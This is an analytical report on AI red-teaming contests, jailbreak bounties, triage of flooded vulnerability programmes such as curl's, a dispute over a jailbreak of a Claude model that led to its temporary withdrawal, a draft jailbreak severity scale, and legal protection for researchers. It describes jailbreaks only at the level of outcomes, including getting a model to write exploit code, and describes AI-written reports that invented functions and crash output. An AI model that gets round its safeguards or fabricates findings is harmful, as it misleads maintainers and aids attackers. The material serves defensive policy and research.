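Gray Swan relaunched its contest site on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far, worth $300,000. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do red-teaming. In the site's first contest, in September 2024, entrants only had to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. The weakest models did so within minutes and the strongest usually within about a day. The most successful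 entrant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because entrants have to set up the material the agent will encounter.

The site's online community has not shrunk from its peak of about 15,000, though Fredrikson says keeping it together has taken a lot of work. The number of contestants fell from almost 2,000 in the spring of 2025 to 464 later that year. This drop is weaker support for Fredrikson's account than it appears, because the prize money fell in proportion, with both contests offering about $86 per participant. At that rate, $300,000 would attract around 3,500 people, so a much smaller turnout in 2026 would be better evidence that skilled entrants have become scarce.

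An average of $86 is poor pay for hundreds of attempts, and most people will have earned less, since prizes go to those near the top of the rankings. Contests attract people who enjoy them or who want to learn. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley recalls asking the judges at DEF CON in 2024 what a model card was. Farley added nine more examples and a failure rate to a rejected report, and by the end of the day had submitted six reports and earned money for four. Researchers at the nonprofit Data & Society also see public red teaming as a way to teach people the limits of AI tools, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*.

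For a few people, taking part leads to a job. Gray Swan's new site has exercises for beginners and certificates that people can show to employers, and the company invites the best performers to join paid tests for its clients. In 2023, Seger and colleagues similarly suggested that AI developers hire people who repeatedly send in useful reports and, after vetting them, give them deeper access to the model. The company also benefits, because it sees how someone works before hiring them.

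The public now gets less data from these contests than before. The conversations from DEF CON 2023 are available through Humane Intelligence. After its second contest, Gray Swan published the software for running the scenarios but only 95 attacks, all against Qwen and none successful against a closed model. It gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the UK and US institutes the full set. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model. Withholding the other attacks keeps criminals from getting ones that work on popular services. It also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results, and the only public attacks are against a model whose existing copies nobody can repair.

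A developer can both hold a contest and publish its model's weights. The Allen Institute had already released OLMo when hackers attacked it at DEF CON, and in 2025 OpenAI held a red-teaming contest on gpt-oss-20b, one of its own open models. When the weights are public, anyone can repeat a winning attack on the same model, look inside it for the cause and test a fix, even long after the contest has ended. Few people at DEF CON could work this way. Most of the accepted reports came through a simple chat page, and McGregor and colleagues note that the event's tools did not suit attacks that use the weights. The event also lasted only two days, which is very little time for that kind of research.

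## Sorting reports and judging how serious a jailbreak is

Unlike a contest, a standing bounty accepts whatever people send all year round, and the company has to work out which reports are true, which are new and which are urgent. Security teams call this triage. A report protects people only after the company has confirmed it and fixed the flaw.

### From a report to a repair

Most teams handle a report in roughly six steps:

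1. Reproduce the flaw by following the reporter's instructions on the current version of the system.
2. Search earlier reports for duplicates, since many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw.
3. Rate how serious the flaw is, which decides how soon someone works on it and often how much it pays.
4. Fix it.
5. Repeat the reporter's steps, and close variants of them, to check that the fix works.
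6. Tell the reporter what the team decided and why.

This process is unusually well documented for curl, a free program that transfers data between computers and has about thirty billion copies in phones, cars and televisions. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's founder and lead developer, describes how seven maintainers dealt with three or four security reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour, but checking whether a report was right took between a few hours and several days, and usually needed more than one person.

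The curl team closed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. For a real vulnerability, they agreed with the reporter on one of four severity levels, from low to critical, and drafted a fix, partly to check that they had understood the problem. They added fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code immediately, without mentioning security. They held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release, to give attackers less time to study the change. Afterwards they published the whole exchange, even for reports they had rejected. Under curl's current disclosure policy, a team member also confirms that a human has seen each report, and the team explains every rejection.

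Jailbreaks complicate several of these steps. Because a model's answers vary, the team has to try a request many times to reproduce a failure. Duplicates are hard to recognise because two requests with no words in common may exploit the same gap in a classifier. The company may learn this only when one fix stops both. The retest also has to include harmless requests, to show how many the fix blocks.

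### What checking costs

If a team spends *h* hours checking each report and a share *p* of the reports are valid, it spends *h* ÷ *p* hours for each valid report. Stenberg writes that more than 15% of reports to curl used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. At one hour per report, that drop raises the checking time per valid report from under 7 hours to over 20. The project also received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, so the team did about twice the checking to find perhaps two-thirds as many real flaws.

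Other programmes have done better. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company Sophos had paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions it had received since December 2017. *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* reports that the share of valid reports on HackerOne, which also hosts curl's reports, stayed at 25% over the year to March 2026.

| Programme | Share of reports that were valid | Checking per valid report, at one hour each |
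|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, year to March 2026 | 25% | 4 hours |
| Sophos, from December 2017 (paid reports only) | 19% | 5.3 hours |
| curl before 2025 | Over 15% | Under 7 hours |
| curl in 2025 | Under 5% | Over 20 hours |

One hour per report is optimistic. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said each report takes hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones. He also quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, not counting fixes. Each finding thus cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check.

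### False reports

Stenberg dates the decline in curl's reports to the second half of 2024. People had begun to submit AI-written reports that described faults in confident detail, and some of those faults did not exist. One report Stenberg showed in the talk named a function that curl does not contain and included made-up technical output from a crash that never happened. Such reports take longer to reject than clumsy ones because they look plausible at first. When Stenberg asked questions, some reporters gave them to the AI and sent back its reply.

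Curl received seven reports in one 16-hour period in January 2026, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. The project ended its bounty on 31 January, having paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019.

Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses, also had a surge in March. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks, but Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334%. Queues also grow when staff fall behind, so new reports may have risen by less than that.

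Bugcrowd traced the reports to three main sources. Beginners were running AI agents and submitting the results unchecked. Other people had built automated systems that submitted near-identical reports in bulk. Some security firms appeared to be sending thin reports from many fake accounts, recording which ones Bugcrowd's staff accepted, and using those decisions to train their own AI to recognize valid findings. Experienced researchers contributed too, and Ross McKerchar, the head of security at Sophos, said that AI agents sometimes misled them.

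In April, the file-sharing company Nextcloud stopped paying rewards because it had found no responsible way to handle the increase in poor reports. It still fixes valid flaws and credits the people who report them. It now accepts AI findings only if the reporter has verified them by hand and can prove them with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Screenshots are weak proof because a reporter can fake them. A small program that triggers the flaw on the company's own machine is much harder to fake.

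Stenberg had tried several milder remedies before ending curl's bounty. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that a form asking people to declare AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. Stenberg decided against charging for each report because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

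Platforms can do more than a single project because they see each person's record across many programmes. Bugcrowd now permanently bans accounts that farm submissions. After ten invalid reports, a person must prove their identity, and ten in a row can lead to a 30-day suspension if the person submitted unchecked AI output. Bugcrowd later made identity checks compulsory for its managed bounties and slowed submissions from accounts with poor records, according to Ford's *Continuing our work to reduce AI slop submissions and protect signal quality*. Identity checks are probably the most important of these measures, since someone with many accounts can evade limits and bans.

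Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues against rejecting reports simply because AI wrote them, on the grounds that nobody can reliably detect AI text and that some of the best researchers use AI. It recommends requiring a working demonstration before a person looks at a report, and using AI to find duplicates and decide which reports staff should read first.

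It is less clear whether ending rewards works. Reports to curl fell sharply in February, but the project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub that month, so some people may not have known where to send them. HackerOne's figures also show no comparable rise over the previous year for Ruby, Node and Rails, which paid bounties too. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins points out that volunteer projects often lack the paid staff who filter reports for large companies. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, suggests reducing rewards instead of ending them. Katie Moussouris, who set up early bounties at Microsoft and for the US government, doubts that small rewards would deter people whose AI does the work almost for free.

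### True reports that arrive faster than repairs

curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and received a different sort of report. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how false reports had almost disappeared by April, while the total had doubled from its 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. The cost of finding each vulnerability had fallen back to under seven hours on the one-hour assumption, yet the maintainers had more work than ever. Later that spring, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, which at a similar valid share means four to five times as many vulnerabilities to repair. Stenberg, who already worked more than 50 hours a week, was spending nearly all of that time on them.

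Better filters do not reduce the work of fixing the flaws that valid reports identify. On HackerOne, submissions rose by 76% in the year to March 2026 while the valid share held steady, so the number of valid reports must also have risen by about 76%. Companies needed that much more capacity to fix the flaws. Moussouris notes that writing and checking repairs is harder to automate than finding flaws.

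The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012 and that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions at the end of March for this reason. It had spent 80% of its money on finding bugs and 20% on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said AI had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

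In July, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and worked on other parts of the program, and no emergency arose, although Stenberg admitted it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The break did not reduce the number of undiscovered flaws. In a weekly letter of 24 October, Stenberg described several days of about ten new reports a day. If each took half a working day to check, they would have occupied five people full-time.

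The project then decided to handle low and medium vulnerabilities in public from 26 October. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says he hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes before release. But attackers can also read about a flaw before users have the fix. An AI company could not easily do the same with jailbreaks, because anyone could use a published jailbreak that still worked, and outsiders without the weights or the classifiers could not write the fix.

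An AI system can find real faults in software and still misjudge how serious they are, as a batch of reports in November shows. curl had signed up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but only 11% of the 45 identified vulnerabilities. Nearly two weeks later, the team had not yet dealt with eleven of the bugs.

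The figure is low partly because curl had begun to classify far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI and human reporters are both poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity. AI has made it easy to demonstrate that a fault exists, but someone still has to decide how much it matters.

### Whether safety bounties face the same flood

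AI companies do not seem to have published how many safety reports they received in 2026, so the evidence is indirect. Invitation-only bounties are fairly well protected against false reports, because the company chooses the testers and can check their claims against its own records. If each report took one hour to review, Anthropic's first bounty would have required 80 minutes of review per valid report.

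Open programmes are more exposed to invented reports. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty opened in the same month as Bugcrowd's surge. Its 50% threshold for prompt injections gives staff a simple way to reject invented ones, but they still have to run the test.

A flood of genuine reports is the greater danger for safety bounties. Entrants at DEF CON in 2024 produced jailbreaks in bulk for $50 each, and outsiders will soon have AI attackers like OpenAI's GPT-Red to do this for them. Unless a bounty pays only for universal jailbreaks, staff may have to group thousands of genuine reports by the weakness involved and decide which weaknesses to fix first, which requires a way to compare jailbreaks.

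### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was took Anthropic's most capable public model out of service for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, for cyber defence. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers passed risky requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

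Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin, so that an attack that got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. Testers inside and outside the company attacked the model before release, and by 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak. As with earlier bounties that had no winner, this made an easy universal jailbreak unlikely but could not exclude a rare one.

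Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had bypassed some of the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

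The two sides partly disagreed about what "jailbreak" means. Refusal training is a safeguard, so getting around it to obtain help the model should withhold is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic reserved the term for attacks that bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. That narrower definition may be more useful for public safety, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and people who have only screenshots cannot check whether an attack meets it.

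On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had also got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

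Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

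Anthropic then tried to reproduce the findings with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method reached into the safety margin but did not unlock any ability unique to the Mythos models.

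Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced more harmful results if someone else had used it. Anthropic also ran the comparison while a great deal of business depended on the outcome.

The government's main complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with its thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official said that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, any gap in the safeguards mattered because the model they protected was so capable. David Sacks, a White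 House adviser, wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with Moussouris, who thought the response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". The researchers had asked questions that people defending their own software would ask, and Moussouris argued that models must answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. Another person told Axios that the episode had created a licensing system in practice, because no company would now risk offending the White House.

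On the published facts, Moussouris has the better argument about Amazon's findings. The official's concern about the model's hidden abilities was reasonable in principle, but it would apply to every jailbreak of a powerful model, however trivial the result. If a government acted on that concern each time, companies would become afraid to learn about flaws.

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards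 and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company admitted that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It did not say how many more. Programmers therefore faced continuing inconvenience so that Anthropic could block a method that, by its own account, had revealed nothing dangerous.

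If Fable 5's weights had been public, the order could not have recalled them, but researchers could have repeated Amazon's test and Anthropic's comparison. During the suspension, the public had to rely on two companies, unnamed officials and one expert Anthropic had chosen to consult.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Developers would use the scale to decide which reports to handle first, and companies and governments could use it to discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way of scoring flaws in ordinary software.

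An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

| | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
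| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the method into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the method? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain is lower if most of the model's suggestions are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker still needs expertise.

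The assessor adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores is a sensible way to build such a scale, because if every extra point meant three times the danger, two extra points would mean nine times.

Two rules modify the total. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous result (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others.

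Suppose a tester gets a protected model to search web applications for one common type of vulnerability, which its classifiers should prevent. Ordinary scanners find most of the same flaws, but the model finds a few that they miss. The tester needed two months to develop the method, must make about ten attempts each time, and has told only the company. An assessor might rate it like this:

- Capability gain is low but above zero, because the model adds something to existing scanners.
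- Breadth is moderate, because the method works on many applications but finds only one type of flaw.
- Ease of weaponisation is low, because each use takes skill and repeated attempts.
- Discoverability is zero, because the method was hard to find and remains secret.

These scores would most likely make it CJS-1, which the company could fix in the normal course of work. If the tester then posted the method online, discoverability would rise to its maximum and the level might rise to CJS-2, although the model had not changed. If a newly released open model could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, capability gain would drop to zero and the level to CJS-0.

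Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been rated serious, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could match its results. The scale would have narrowed the argument to whether the method produced anything that other available models could not. Both sides could have tested that, though the government could still have disagreed.

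Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so the scale has the same weakness as marginal risk. Its ratings can fall while the total danger rises. This matters little when a company is only deciding what to fix first.

The zero for a secret method is harder to defend. Stenberg often receives detailed duplicate reports from people who seem to have run the same AI tools. If one tester has found a jailbreak, someone else may soon find it, so a company should probably give only modest credit for secrecy. The rule against lowering a level stops a company from explaining away a high score, but the company can still assign a low score at the start, and it has commercial reasons to do so. Outside assessors, or at least published reasons for each score, would help.

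Teams can also judge severity without a formula. curl's team discourages using the standard software scoring system in its own records, and mainly compares a new flaw with recent ones and with a short set of guidelines. Comparison with past cases is quick and keeps ratings consistent within one team, but people elsewhere can follow it only if they can read the earlier cases. curl publishes its cases, while AI companies mostly keep their jailbreaks secret, so a shared scale is more useful to them.

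### How companies have used the scale since

Anthropic proposed to match the speed of its response to the jailbreak's severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it would start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night, and opened a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

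The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, followed Anthropic and its partners in November 2026 by proposing its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) writes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four points.

There is much less evidence that anyone uses such ratings on real reports. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the HackerOne programme, such as the number of reports, the levels it assigned or its response times. The worked examples in its draft are hypothetical or historical. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether two assessors would give the same jailbreak the same level, which is the minimum a shared scale must achieve. Anthropic could test this without revealing any jailbreak methods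 by having its partners separately rate the same past reports and publishing how often they agreed.

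## Protecting people who report flaws and passing reports on

A company can sort only the reports that people are willing to send. A tester looking for flaws in a closed model usually needs an account, which the developer can cancel, and may have to break the developer's rules to run the test. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the same test on their own computer without the developer's permission.

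### What testers of closed models risk

To a company's monitoring system, a researcher trying to get past a safeguard looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public interest research. The paper omits most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but it does describe the case of coauthor Reid Southen, an artist who had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same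 model.

When the paper appeared, the terms of service of most large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Some of these companies said they welcomed outside research but did not explain when it would be acceptable. A tester who broke the terms risked a ban and a lawsuit.

Two American laws add to that risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. Lawyers disagree about how such laws apply to someone who only types unusual requests into a chatbot. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, but a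 researcher could reasonably worry about facing the same argument.

People who test downloaded weights avoid most of these problems. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could attack their own copy without losing an account. But Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit, and some images are illegal to produce on any computer.

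It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent. The paper relies on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. Some of them said that researchers chose milder tests or shared their findings only with close contacts. Everyone in these conversations had decided to do safety research despite the risks, so the paper could not count the people who had been deterred.

### The two halves of a safe harbour

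A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Many software companies had already made such promises to security researchers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had made some too, but mostly for traditional flaws such as unauthorised access to an account. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending the promises to cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including harmful answers.

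The legal half of their proposal protects researchers from lawsuits. The company would promise to:

- make no DMCA claim against them for getting round technical protections;
- treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking laws;
- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research;
- state publicly that they acted in good faith if somebody else sues them.

The technical half protects researchers' access to the model. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would not restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests. It would also have independent reviewers consider requests for access, let researchers appeal against suspensions, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

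In return, researchers would test only the systems the company listed, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide, at their "sole discretion", whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company with that power could withdraw its protection from a researcher whose results embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard that researchers could use to defend themselves in court.

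The technical half is harder to put into practice because the company must distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. A university or nonprofit could vet people in advance, give them access keys that the company could trace back to the institution, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. But a company that chose its own partners could leave out the institutions most critical of it.

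The other solution is to let researchers appeal after a suspension, with published criteria, a deadline and reasons for the decision. This costs less to set up and lets the company stop a possible attack immediately. The researcher still loses access during the appeal, so a slow process would offer little protection. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

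### What companies and governments have adopted

In response to an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies were still discouraging safety research through the implied threat of a ban.

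Bounty platforms can spread such promises by giving their customers standard wording. HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls, so a travel firm whose chatbot runs on another company's model could probably authorise tests of its own service but not of the underlying model.

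Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide, a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether research was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. This is a clear improvement on the terms that Longpre and colleagues criticised, but companies have to opt in to this AI version, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default in new programmes. The launch announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not list any companies that had adopted the new wording.

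No company can promise that the government will not prosecute a tester. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as work on a security flaw or vulnerability. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who breaks into a chatbot's database to report the flaw fits the definition much better than someone who tests whether the chatbot gives racist advice.

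Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. The US Copyright Office considers new exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused this one, although the Justice Department and members of Congress had written in support of protecting AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The decision did clarify the legal status of some research techniques.

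The Office gave two main reasons for refusing. It found too little evidence that section 1201 deterred researchers, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains. It also concluded that the harm came from companies' control of their own platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The second reason is persuasive on bans, because an exemption would prevent some lawsuits but would not make a company reopen an account.

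The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must send their first comments by 7 December 2026. Any exemptions it recommends would run from October 2027. It is unclear from the Office's summary whether AI research is among the ten classes.

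The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, forbids companies that sign it from taking "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes account bans, so the code contains something like both parts of the 2024 proposal.

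Evaluators keep this protection as long as they follow the company's published disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone.

The code's main limitation is that it protects evaluators the company has selected. The company must publish its selection criteria, but the code does not clearly cover a member of the public who finds a flaw through an ordinary account. It lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties only as examples of how a company can learn about problems.

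### Confidentiality agreements

Testers who join a private bounty face less risk of a ban because they have the company's permission. In exchange, they give up much of their freedom to talk about the results. Under the rules of Anthropic's private bounty, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to reveal anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers and any jailbreak they find. The restriction continues after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak, and the published rules set no end date. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

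OpenAI requires participants in its private biology bounty to sign a confidentiality agreement, but its announcement does not describe the terms, so applicants cannot tell from it whether they could publish anything after OpenAI fixes a flaw.

| Arrangement | What a tester may publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | Their participation; anything else requires consent | No fixed date, even after a repair |
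| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Anthropic's policy on ordinary security flaws | The flaw | After notice from Anthropic |
| EU code, for external evaluators | Their findings | Within 30 business days, with rare exceptions |
| Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal | Their findings, if the law allows | Usually after 90 days |

Companies want secrecy mainly to gain time to fix flaws. In its policy on ordinary security flaws, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing so that nobody is harmed in the meantime. The case for secrecy is stronger for a universal jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons, because a published method could help someone find a variant that still works after the fix. The original method might also work on another company's model.

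Longpre and colleagues object that excessive caution isolates researchers, keeps them from repeating each other's experiments, and delays the public from learning about problems. Companies also have an interest in hiding embarrassing results. If only the company can approve publication, outsiders hear about a failure only when the company chooses to tell them.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different information. A tester could reveal that a universal jailbreak existed, when they reported it and how long the company took to fix it, without revealing how it worked. The public would learn something useful about the safeguard, and an attacker would gain very little. Anthropic's rules forbid even this without consent, which is stricter than the danger requires. Anthropic has published a good deal about its earlier bounties, but it decided what to include.

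Under the EU code, a company cannot delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of them. It can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify, while a study of how often a model gives biased answers would not. However, bounty participants might not count as external evaluators under the code, so the code does not necessarily override the agreements they sign.

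Confidentiality can also leave other companies' users exposed, because attacks that work on a strong model often work on weaker ones too, as Gray Swan's contest showed. A participant in Anthropic's private bounty who finds a jailbreak that also works on ChatGPT needs Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI.

### Why reports reach only one company

Most testers have not signed such an agreement, but they may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest to security agencies, public databases of AI failures and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics.

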